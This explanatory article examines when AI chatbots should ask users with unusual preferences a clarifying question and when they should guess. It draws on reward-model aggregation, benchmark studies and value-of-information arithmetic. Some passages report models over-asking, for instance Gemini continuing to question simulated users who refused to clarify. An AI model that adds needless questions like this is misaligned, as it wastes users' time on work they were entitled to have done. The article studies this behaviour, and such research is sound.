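# When AI systems should ask users with unusual preferences a clarifying question and when they should guess

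## Reward models, flagged users and the choice between asking and guessing

Chatbots and other generative AI systems work from short requests that leave most details open. A system can guess what the user wants or ask a clarifying question first. Guesses draw on what other people have wanted, so they tend to suit users with common preferences and fail users with rare ones. Questions could correct this, but they take the user's time, and the users who would be asked the most questions may be those already missing from the training data.

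*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses the running example of a user who asks a chatbot to plan a trip to a city she has never visited. Most of the chatbot's users spend freely when they travel, but she is one of a minority who watch their costs, and she does not mention it. The chatbot has information about the sights and about visitors in general but none about her, so its best guess is that she shares the majority's taste, and it gives her an itinerary that costs more than she wanted to pay. She could have said more at the outset, but she does not know the city and cannot easily tell which of her preferences will matter there. Asking her which of two places she would rather visit might have been enough to correct the guess, though for a typical user the same question would mostly have confirmed it.

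### How a shared reward comes to favour the larger group

The guess comes from how developers train such systems. They collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers people preferred. A typical entry holds a prompt, the answer an annotator preferred and the answer the annotator rejected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators make these judgements under instructions, under time pressure and within a culture, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

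From the preference data developers train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. It is usually a language model with a changed final layer, so that it outputs a single number, the reward, in place of text. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

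Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Developers fit the model by adjusting the rewards to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

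The formula has no term for the person who is choosing. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when groups of people disagree, the fitted probability is, given enough data, the average of the groups' own probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data.

Suppose that, in the traveller's case, 80% of the comparisons come from people who choose the expensive itinerary nine times in ten, and 20% from people who choose the cheap one nine times in ten. The pooled probability of choosing the expensive itinerary is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.05 in reward. A reward model fitted to the majority alone would put the expensive itinerary 2.2 ahead, and one fitted to the minority alone would put it 2.2 behind. Pooling therefore weakens the majority's preference and reverses the minority's. The weakening does the majority little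 harm, because a chatbot that seeks the higher reward will still lean towards the expensive itinerary. It would do so even if the groups were split 55% to 45%, where the pooled probability is 0.54. The lead disappears only at an even split, but equal rewards don't solve the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user wants formal answers and another wants casual ones, and the shared reward rates the two styles about equally and serves neither user.

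Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between the shared reward and the reward that would fit one group alone. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data falls, so it is highest for small groups with unusual tastes. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that does not distinguish between users can always give the more popular answer, which leaves 49% unhappy every time, or it can randomise, giving each answer as often as people prefer it, which still leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

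A shared reward also does not capture how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training on pooled data ranks answers by their Borda count, here the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. They illustrate the result with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training then removes information about the grant from the chatbot's answers. Most users gain slightly, while low-income students lose advice they rely on to work out how to afford college. If each high-income user gained 1 unit of benefit and each low-income user lost 10, the average user would be 1.2 units worse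 off. The ranking would still be the same, because the data record only which answer each person preferred.

Developers often reduce several annotators' labels to a single majority label before training a reward model, as *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes. This hides disagreement that would otherwise shrink the winning answer's lead. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models favoured one answer about as decisively where annotators had split as where they had agreed, so a large lead is weak evidence that a particular user will share the preference. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same aggregation problem, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

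### What personalisation adds, and why new users are still a problem

A personalised reward model also takes information about the user as input, so the same answer can earn different rewards for different people. The designs that Dong and colleagues compare range from a separate reward model for every user to a single model that receives a user identifier along with the prompt. The model of Barreto and colleagues learns a set of answer features from many raters, which might include length or formality. It represents each person by a list of weights, which are positive for features the person likes and negative for those they dislike. The reward is the weighted sum of the features. Because everyone shares the features, the system only has to learn the weights for a new person.

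Any argument for asking users a question depends on how much the answer would improve the chatbot's choices, and for whom. In the itinerary example, a chatbot that gives everyone the expensive plan matches the user's own choice 74% of the time, while one that first learns which group the user belongs to matches it 90% of the time. All of the improvement goes to the minority, whose rate rises from 10% to 90%, while the majority's stays at 90%.

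Estimating the weights, however, requires feedback from the user. In the experiments of Barreto and colleagues, mostly with synthetic raters, the model adapted well to a new user after the user ranked about 30 pairs of answers. Dong and colleagues tested adaptation with 30 to 300 pairs per new user. Real people tend to supply less. PRISM is a dataset of conversations in which participants gave feedback on chatbots' answers. The PRISM users in the experiments of *One Adapts to Any* (2026) averaged 6 conversations each, even after the experimenters removed everyone with fewer than 6. One conversation can yield several comparisons, so the shortfall is smaller than it looks. Still, few travellers would probably rank 30 pairs of answers to get one itinerary.

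A system that must answer a user it has no history for faces what researchers call the cold-start problem. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) says that people care about only a few of the many things on which preferences could differ, and that they rarely state those few upfront. It proposes asking a small number of questions and inferring the rest from correlations across the population. For instance, users who want detailed explanations often also value worked examples. This should work well for people whose preferences follow the usual correlations, but presumably less well for someone who wants detailed explanations and dislikes worked examples.

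A further difficulty is that training a personalised reward model still minimises error over all users together, so common preferences weigh more. More data per user would not necessarily fix this. Using simulated users, *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that personalised reward models, too, predicted common preferences better than rare ones.

### Minority users, underrepresented users and flagged users

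Zhao and colleagues measure how rare a user's preferences are by the support rate, which is the proportion of other users who would make the same choice between two answers, averaged over all the pairs on which the user has a preference. Minority users are those whose preferences are rare in the preference data, and majority users are those whose preferences are common there. The cutoff between them is a convention. Zhao and colleagues took the 15% of users with the lowest support rates as the minority in one of their datasets, while Dong and colleagues count someone as a minority user if the majority vote matches that person's choices less than half the time.

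Neither definition mentions race, income or gender. Underrepresented users are members of social groups that supplied little of the preference data. The low-income students in the college example are underrepresented and also want something that the other users do not, but either can be true without the other. One of the simulated users in the tests of Zhao and colleagues prefers job-hunting advice in verse, a taste with no obvious tie to any social group. A traveller from a country that contributed almost no annotators may want exactly the itinerary that everyone else wants. A reward model can serve her well, and questioning every visitor from her country would waste her time.

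A deployed system typically has no record of who belongs to the minority, so it has to infer this from whatever it has observed. A flagged user is one the system has marked as likely to have preferences that its reward model predicts badly. The system will flag some majority users by mistake and miss some minority users. Even a correct flag only lowers confidence in the usual guess, without supplying a better one. A flagged traveller might be short of money, dislike museums, or want to spend far more than anybody else.

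### Two reasons to be unsure what a user wants

A system's uncertainty can come from the request or from the user. Request ambiguity comes from the wording. "How far is Cambridge from the airport?" could refer to the English city or the one in Massachusetts, whoever sends it. User uncertainty is about what this person prefers, even when the request is clear. "Write two lines thanking my landlord for fixing the boiler" is a clear task, but some people would want the note formal and others would want it chatty. "Plan me a weekend in Cambridge" has both problems. Even once it is clear which Cambridge the user means, her budget and her opinion of museums are still unknown.

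Park and colleagues treat vague wording and unstated preferences together, as details that a user has left out. For flagged users, it is better to separate them. A flag concerns the person, while most research on clarifying questions concerns the wording of requests, so its results do not automatically apply to flagged users. An experiment may show that questions improve answers to vague requests without showing that they help a user with unusual preferences whose request was clear. A system that asks only when the wording is vague will also never ask a user who wants a chatty note but whose request looks clear without saying so.

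### What the system can do

The chatbot can guess what the flagged traveller wants, based on what most travellers like or on hints in her messages. It can also ask her. A direct question about her budget would probably be the most informative, but she may not want to disclose her finances. Park and colleagues give this as one reason why the system in their model asks about individual features of the trip instead. Or the chatbot can give several answers, such as a cheap itinerary and an expensive one, and let her pick, but then she has to spend time reading both.

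There are three main positions on whether a system should ask a user with unusual preferences a clarifying question or guess. The first is that it should ask when the expected gain from her reply exceeds the interaction cost, meaning the time, effort and disclosure the question requires of her. The second is that it should infer her preferences from her wording and past behaviour without asking, and offer alternatives when the inference is uncertain. The third is that, in fairness, underrepresented users should not have to do extra work to get answers as good as other people's, so a system should keep down their elicitation burden, the total interaction cost a person or group bears so that the system can learn their preferences.

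## How often language models ask, and why they usually guess

Most language models answer ambiguous requests without asking for clarification, even when they would call the same requests ambiguous if asked. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models the same 1,000 questions under two sets of instructions, one to answer each question and the other to judge whether it was ambiguous. The questions came from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators marked ambiguous questions and wrote out the possible readings. For instance, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

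When told to answer, the models asked a clarifying question on 0.2% to 4.9% of the 575 ambiguous items. GPT-4.1 asked on 0.3% of them, although it had judged 75.5% of them ambiguous. The instruction to answer may have discouraged questions. Most of the models are also old, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. The age of the two Claude models is unclear because the paper calls them version 3.5 in its text and 4.5 in an appendix.

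Su and Cardie describe the pattern as "knowing but not showing", which somewhat overstates what the models know. GPT-4.1 also called 52% of the unambiguous questions ambiguous, and GPT-4o did so for 62%. Each model's average accuracy across the two kinds of question was between 51% and 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A chatbot that asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous would therefore ask many people unnecessary questions. The few times the models did ask for clarification, they didn't target the ambiguous questions well either. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked the most, did so on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the unambiguous ones.

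Su and Cardie then added Wikipedia passages relevant to each question. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked even less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and four models stopped asking altogether. The passages seem to have made the questions look answerable, although they did not show which reading the user meant. Similarly, a chatbot that searches the web before planning a trip might become less likely to ask about the traveller's budget, even though the search results would not contain it.

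### Asking rates under other instructions

Models ask more when the gap in a request is obvious. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed the thing each prompt referred to, and five models then asked for clarification or refused to answer on 33.7% of prompts. They guessed on the rest, with some loss of accuracy. Among the 469 cases where a model answered both the full and the stripped version of a prompt, it was right only on the full version in 97 and only on the stripped version in 20.

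Models also ask more when the instructions offer asking as an option. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had ten models choose between asking and answering at each turn of 6,120 short dialogues. Every dialogue opens with an ambiguous request, so the models should always ask first, and they did so between 53% and 89% of the time. A simulated user then replied in one of six ways, such as giving a precise answer, giving a vague one or refusing to clarify.

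Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer prematurely, and more so as a dialogue goes on. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, asked a clarifying question after about 87% of opening requests but followed up on only 36.5% of vague replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash instead asked too much. They followed up on about 95% of vague replies, but also on more than half of the precise ones. Gemini kept asking 85% of the simulated users who had refused to clarify.

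The evidence that models get worse with each turn is weaker than it looks. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 78% on the first turn to 57% on the second. But for all ten models, second-turn accuracy is within one percentage point of first-turn accuracy multiplied by accuracy in handling the user's reply. We would expect this if a model got credit on the second turn only when its first decision was also right. Scores would then fall even if the model's judgement stayed the same.

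Models do not always answer better after asking a well-timed question. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) tested models on a game in which they picked the object that a description referred to. GPT-5-mini tended to ask about the harder items. When it could not ask, it got 71% of those items right, compared with 91% of all items. Giving it people's answers to its questions did not improve its performance.

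### Why training may favour guessing

One explanation for the guessing is that annotators judge each reply on its own. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that annotators usually read a conversation and rank possible next replies. Suppose a user asks how far Cambridge is from the airport. To an annotator who has the English city in mind, a reply that gives the distance looks complete, while asking which Cambridge looks like a delay. The annotator doesn't see how the conversation would continue after the question, or how a user who meant Cambridge, Massachusetts would react to the answer. A model trained on many such rankings would learn that answers earn more reward than questions.

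Their remedy is to label a reply by how the conversation turns out:

1. They first fine-tune a model on clarifying questions written by GPT-4, so that it can produce questions of its own.
2. For each request, the model proposes six clarifying questions, and a separate model gives a direct answer.
3. The researchers create one simulated user for each answer that annotators recorded for the request. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question according to the answer it wants.
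4. A model reads the reply and gives a final answer.
5. Each question earns a score equal to the share of simulated users who ended up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer earns a score in the same way, and wins any tie.
6. The scores determine which reply is preferred in each pair, and the model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

In the Cambridge case, a direct answer about the English city satisfies one of two simulated users and scores 0.5. Asking which Cambridge the user means scores 1 if the final answers are right for both users. If only one final answer is right, asking also scores 0.5, and the tie is broken in favor of the direct answer.

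This scheme gives rare readings unusually high weight because it counts each recorded answer as one user, no matter how many people would have wanted that answer. Ordinary preference data instead weight each group by its size. A reading that no annotator thought of still gets no weight.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AmbigQA with three small base models. They measured performance with an F1 score, which is high when a system gives all the answers its users expect and few others.

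| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on simulated outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Training on outcomes gave the best questions with every base model, but much of the gain disappeared when the system had to decide for itself whether to ask. It asked on 56% to 61% of requests. With Llama 2, its decisions matched the human ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions at the same asking rate. Its decisions were better by another measure, which counts whether the system answered directly when the question was clear and its answer would have been right.

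The gains from asking may also be inflated. GPT-4 played the user in the evaluation and had access to the intended answer. The researchers discarded replies that stated this answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. Asking raised Llama 2's score even on unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions can help even when a request is clear. It seems at least as likely that the simulated user's replies hinted at the answer. Someone who really wanted to know the distance to Cambridge could not give such hints, because they would not know the answer.

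The evidence for this explanation is indirect, and Zhang and colleagues call it speculation. The ordinary reward model in their comparison only ranked clarifying questions against each other. Its mixed results suggest that single-turn ratings are a poor guide to which question to ask, but they do not show that annotators prefer answers over clarifying questions. Su and Cardie also suspect that training rewards hide what models know about ambiguity, but they did not test this either.

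Training can make models ask much more often. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), trained to ask when a question is valuable, asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set. It chose correctly between asking and answering on 84% of vague and clear instructions combined.

### Putting a price on questions

Zhang and colleagues' method penalises a question only when asking and guessing would lead to equally good answers, so any improvement, however small, justifies asking. Other experiments set an explicit penalty for asking. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), models built structures from coloured blocks, following instructions that sometimes left out the colour or the number. The natural inference is that a missing detail matches the structure built just before. In a pilot with no penalty for questions, models asked on almost every underspecified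 trial. The researchers could not tell whether this came from real uncertainty or a habit of always asking, so in the main experiment they deducted 5 points per question. A correct structure earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 10.

The models worked with two scripted partners, each of whom gave 20 instructions, 12 of them underspecified. The natural inference was always right with Pragmatic Pia, but wrong on 8 of the 12 with Literal Lisa. Asking a question earns a net 5 points if the builder then gets the structure right, while a guess with probability p of being right earns 20p − 10 points on average. Asking therefore scores higher on average when p is below 75%. Once builders have learned what their partners are like, they should ask Lisa about all 12 underspecified instructions and never ask Pia.

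| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the three models came close to this policy. GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking once questions lost points, which suited Pia but not Lisa. Gemini still asked about nearly everything and wasted almost 60 points per session on Pia's instructions. Claude asked somewhat less than Gemini but also made little distinction between the partners.

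GPT-5.1 asked least often, even though its confidence ratings varied most between partners. In a separate experiment, Bila and colleagues had the models rate their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. When instructions were underspecified, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, compared with 0.28 points lower for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude.

This experiment probably comes closest to the situation of a user with unusual preferences, because the usual assumption tends to fail for Lisa and the models had feedback from which to learn this. But Lisa is unusual in how she gives instructions rather than in what she prefers. The builder also gets feedback after every structure on whether it guessed correctly, which a chatbot usually doesn't get after planning someone's holiday.

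Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) set a much smaller penalty for asking in *When to Ask, When to Answer*. In their task, a shop assistant has to work out which item a customer means, such as which of several jackets. A correct answer earns 1 point, an incorrect one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1, with up to three questions allowed. The penalty for a question is thus a twentieth of the difference between a right and a wrong answer, compared with a quarter in the building game.

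They first gave the task to Qwen2.5-7B without training it or telling it to identify the item. It asked a question in 51.9% of the episodes where the item was already clear, and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions offered further help, such as adding an item to the cart. It earned an average of 0.486 points per episode, less than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking.

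The BACE method separates writing a question from deciding whether to ask it. One model, trained to imitate an ideal questioner, writes a possible question and a possible answer at each turn. A second component, the chooser, tracks which items are still possible, estimates how many points asking or answering will lead to, and picks the option with the higher estimate. Only the chooser continues to learn, using the points earned as feedback.

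BACE averaged 0.940 points and the imitating model alone averaged 0.938, so the extra component added almost nothing overall. But in the episodes that called for three questions, BACE stopped after the right number 83% of the time, compared with 67% for imitation alone.

In over 99% of its decisions, BACE followed the simple rule of asking as long as more than one item remained. The rule is hard to beat in this test because each question deducts a twentieth of the value of a correct answer, so asking once is worthwhile unless the assistant is at least 95% sure. The test also gives the system a list of the possible items, with only one item on the list when the request is clear. Neither feature carries over easily to uncertainty about the user. Nobody can supply a complete list of what a traveller might want, and a question about her finances may bother her enough to outweigh a twentieth of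 the value of a good itinerary.

### When people ask

People do not ask about every ambiguity either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues in which one person told another how to build a structure in the video game Minecraft. About three-quarters of the dialogues contained at least one clarifying question, but the researchers found only one case of a question near an ambiguous reference such as "that" or "the red end". Builders usually went ahead and then checked with a question such as "like that?"

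When people asked questions, they asked about the task, such as which colour to use or which way the blocks should face. The language models that Madge and colleagues tested did the reverse, asking more about ambiguous references and less about the task. Llama 3.3 asked a relevant question about 5 of the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the game, while the human builders asked about none of them. The models were instructed to ask whenever something was unclear, so this is not their default behaviour.

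The builders' habit made sense in their setting. Many of the ambiguous remarks were expressions of approval, such as "that's perfect", and the builder didn't need to know what "that" meant. Mistakes were also fairly easy to fix, because the partner could see the structure and correct it at once, though one builder who guessed at "the same thing on the other side" still had to revise extensively. A traveler may not discover that an itinerary is bad until the trip, when it is too late to revise it.

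People also adjust to their partner. In Bila and colleagues' building game, half of the human participants (40 people) typed at least one question, even though they knew of no benefit from asking and got no reply. They asked on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. The models made almost no such adjustment. These percentages don't describe people in general, because they leave out the half who never asked.

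### What developers want and what their models do

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *introducing the model spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the defaults of the first version. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, gives the second version's heading as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Stating an assumption lets a model guess while showing the user what to correct. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent. Its example is a model that deletes all of a user's files when told to clean up the desktop. These rules leave the model to judge when a question is necessary or appropriate.

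Models from different developers ask at very different rates. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models simulated office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user, and ran each model 100 times. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, presumably after they had already acted on some guesses.

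*LHAW* (2026) used a language model to judge the quality of such questions. Among trials in which the model being tested asked questions, the judge found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary ones in 38% of its trials and that the Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Still, these differences suggest that how often a model asks depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

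### Asking rates by type of user

Nearly all of these results concern ambiguous requests, so they do not measure how often a model asks a clarifying question when the request is clear but the user's preferences are unusual.

One of ClarifyMT-Bench's twelve categories is an exception. It covers requests that involve a subjective standard, such as "Recommend a good movie." The wording is clear, but a good answer depends on the person. The models asked first on 59% (DeepSeek-V3) to 99% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of these requests. So models can recognise that taste matters, at least when the request openly calls for a judgement and asking is one of two options they are given. Luo and colleagues also found that the questions were worse when the missing information was a hidden preference than when it was something concrete, such as a name.

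Few studies compare different kinds of user. The simulated users of Luo and colleagues differ in how they reply to questions, and Pia and Lisa differ in how they give instructions. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports the share of an AI agent's turns that contained a question, with separate figures for speakers of standard American English, speakers of African American English and people outside the United States. These figures could help show whether underrepresented users face more questions, but they cover questions of every kind, and we can't infer from a user's dialect or country whether their preferences are rare.

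None of these comparisons separates majority from minority users, so it is unknown whether minority users currently get more or fewer clarifying questions than other people. The building game gives some reason to expect little difference. Gemini and Claude each asked the two partners nearly the same number of questions, and GPT-5.1 asked almost none of either, even after feedback had shown that the usual guess failed for one of them.

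## The case for asking when the expected gain exceeds the cost

A question takes up the user's time whether or not the reply turns out to matter. The most natural rule is therefore to ask when the expected improvement in the answer is worth more to the user than that time, and to guess otherwise. Park and colleagues point out that ideal users would similarly state exactly the preferences that are worth the time it takes to state them. The traveller doesn't know the city well enough to do this, but the chatbot does, so it is better placed to judge which questions are worth her time.

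A system that follows this rule wastes less of the user's time than one that asks whenever it is unsure, because many of the details it is unsure about don't affect the answer. It also serves minority users better than one that never asks, if it has some idea who they are.

### How much a question can be worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves the decision that follows. Suppose a chatbot believes that 80% of travellers spend freely and 20% watch their costs, and that it can offer two plans with these values:

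| | Expensive plan | Cheap plan |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller who spends freely (80%) | 10 | 6 |
| Traveller who watches her costs (20%) | 2 | 10 |

The expensive plan is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 on average and the cheap one 6.8, so without asking the chatbot would offer the expensive plan. This loses nothing if the traveller spends freely, but it loses 8 if she watches her costs. The average loss, 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, is the expected regret. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, define it as follows:

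$$\text{ExpRegret}(r^*) = \sum_{g} P(g)\,\Big[\max_{r} U(g, r) - U(g, r^*)\Big]$$

Here g is something the user might want, P(g) is its probability, and U(g, r) is the value of answer r to a user who wants g. The answer r* is the one the system would give without asking. Expected regret is also called the expected value of perfect information, because it is the system's average gain from learning exactly what the user wants.

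Real questions usually reveal less than that, so expected regret is an upper limit on what a question can be worth. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate the value of a particular question q from the replies it might get:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

V(b) is the average value of the best answer under the system's current beliefs b, and b_y is its beliefs after reply y. Suppose the chatbot asks the traveller which of two sights she would rather visit, and her choice correctly indicates her true type nine times in ten. If the chatbot follows her reply, the average value of its plan rises from 8.4 to 9.52. The question is therefore worth 1.12, and the chatbot should ask it if the burden of answering is less than that.

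Uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a reply has no positive information value if it changes neither the system's beliefs nor the value of its later actions. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a planner choosing a blend of ingredients for sweets with inaccurate prices. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so the planner loses nothing by not asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the best blend. Similarly, a chatbot may not know whether a traveller prefers medieval or modern art, but if the city has only one museum, the answer would probably not change the plan.

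### Whether people follow the rule

People seem to ask clarifying questions roughly as the rule would suggest. In the first of two experiments by Tsvilodub and colleagues, 125 participants read short scenes in which someone asked a question, such as a customer asking "What drinks do you have?" Participants could reply by listing every drink, listing just one category, such as soft drinks, or asking what the customer was after. The researchers varied whether the customer was equally likely to want either category or almost certain to want one of them, and whether each category held two drinks or four.

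When there were many drinks, participants asked more often if they did not know what the customer wanted. When there were few, they tended to list everything, and uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked. Expected regret can explain this. The researchers fitted a model in which an answer from the right category is worth 1 and one from the wrong category is worth 0. The estimated penalty for listing everything was 0.11 with few drinks and 0.32 with many. A bartender with few drinks can therefore keep expected regret down to 0.11 by listing them all, however little he knows about what the customer wants.

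The second experiment had 120 participants and used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In some scenes a mistake was minor, like opening the wrong cabinet, and in others it was serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each of several actions. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points when there was any doubt about what the instruction meant, and by about 4.5 points when mistakes were serious. The second effect may be very small, since its 95% interval ran from 0.4 to 8.5 points.

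Adding a third cabinet did not make participants more likely to ask, although it made them less willing to open one without asking. This is consistent with the rule, because a guess between two cabinets is already wrong half the time, which may be enough to make asking worthwhile. A chatbot that guesses the majority preference when 10% of users differ has a much smaller chance of error, and the cabinet scenes do not show what people would do at those odds.

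The researchers did not vary the cost of asking in either experiment, so the results provide little evidence about how people weigh that cost against the expected gain. Participants also imagined asking questions rather than answering them. A user who has to answer might prefer fewer questions.

### A population with two kinds of taste

The examples so far concern a single decision. Park and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a population of users, using a deliberately simple model. An answer has n details, and each user has a yes-or-no preference about each one. For a trip, each detail might be a choice between an expensive activity and a cheap one. The model has four steps:

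1. Each user belongs to one of two clusters. Members of one cluster start out preferring the expensive option for every detail, and members of the other start out preferring the cheap option.
2. Each preference then flips with probability p, the noise rate, which is below one half. For instance, a traveller on a tight budget may still want one expensive dinner.
3. The system knows the sizes of the clusters and the noise rate, but not which cluster the user belongs to. It asks about k of the details and learns the user's true preferences on them.
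4. It guesses the remaining n − k details and gets B of them wrong.

The user's utility is then

$$U(k, B) = n - k - B$$

Asking a question lowers a user's utility by as much as getting one detail wrong. Asking about a detail guarantees that the system gets it right, but the loss from asking cancels out that benefit. A question can therefore raise the user's utility overall only by helping the system guess the other details.

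To maximise average utility, the system should work out which cluster the user more likely belongs to and follow that cluster's taste on everything it has not asked about. When the noise rate p is near zero, a single reply is almost enough to identify the cluster. When p is near one half, the system learns little about the user's cluster from a reply, and even knowing the cluster would barely help it predict her other preferences. Park and colleagues find that with equal clusters and more than two details, asking one question is best at some low noise rates and asking none is best at some high ones.

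The minority users in this model have unusual but predictable preferences, because they tend to share the same taste. A question would help less with a traveller whose preferences fit neither cluster.

### Why a small minority gets no questions

Suppose there is no noise, so one reply reveals all of a user's preferences, and a share m of users belongs to the minority. If the system gives everyone the majority's taste, it makes n × m errors per user on average, where n is the number of details it must choose. If it asks everyone one question, it makes no errors, but every user has to answer, which counts as much as one error. Asking is therefore better on average only if m is greater than 1/n, which is about 17% with six details and 3% with thirty. Noise makes a single question less useful and raises this threshold.

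With six details and a 10% minority, a question would save each minority user 5 units, but each majority user would lose 1. Averaged over all users, the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 0.9, so a system that maximises average utility would ask nobody, even though it gives every user equal weight. Park and colleagues find that when 90% of users are in one cluster and there are three or six details, asking nothing is best at every noise rate. With more details, it is sometimes better to ask one question. With 30 details, two or more questions can be best if the larger cluster is only moderately large, because the first reply may leave real doubt about which cluster the user is in.

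Park and colleagues conclude that maximising average utility systematically underserves minority users. This is a serious objection to the rule, but it depends on the system knowing nothing about individual users before it asks. Such a system must at first treat everyone alike, so it asks everyone or no one. A system with even a rough idea of who might belong to the minority can apply the same rule and get a different result.

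### What a flag changes

Park and colleagues' model has no flag. The example below adds one, using invented numbers and arithmetic not taken from their paper. Suppose there are ten details, the noise rate is 0.1 and a question costs 1. Let m now be the probability that a particular user belongs to the minority.

If the system guesses the majority's taste on every detail, it makes 10 × 0.1 = 1 error on average for a majority user and 10 × 0.9 = 9 for a minority user. If the probability that a user is in the minority is m, the expected number of errors is (1 − m) × 1 + m × 9 = 1 + 8m.

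If the system asks about one detail, it has nine left to guess. Nine times in ten, the user's reply fits her cluster, and the system then makes 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 errors on average. The other time, her reply is atypical, so the system follows the wrong cluster and makes 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 errors on average. The expected number of errors is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 8.1 = 1.62 for either kind of user. Counting the question as equivalent to one error brings the total to 2.62.

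Asking is therefore better when 1 + 8m is greater than 2.62, which means that m must exceed about 0.20. But when m is above about 0.80, the system does better to guess the minority's taste without asking.

Suppose that 10% of users belong to the minority, and that a flag catches 80% of them but wrongly marks 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 users, it marks 80 of the 100 minority users and 90 of the 900 majority users. The probability that a flagged user belongs to the minority is 80/170, or 0.47. For an unflagged user, it is 20/830, or 0.02.

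| What the system knows | m | Cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag available | 0.10 | 1.80 | 2.62 | Guess |
| User is flagged | 0.47 | 4.76 | 2.62 | Ask |
| User is not flagged | 0.02 | 1.19 | 2.07 | Guess |

Asking an unflagged user costs less than 2.62 because the system should guess the majority's taste on the other nine details whatever she replies. At such a low m, an unusual reply is more likely to come from a majority user with one unusual preference than from a minority user, so the question would settle only the detail it asks about.

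Asking only the flagged users lowers the average cost from 1.80 to 1.44, even though 90 of them are majority users who did not need the question. Asking everyone would raise it to 2.62. So the rule can still lead the system to ask minority users questions, depending on how accurate the flag is.

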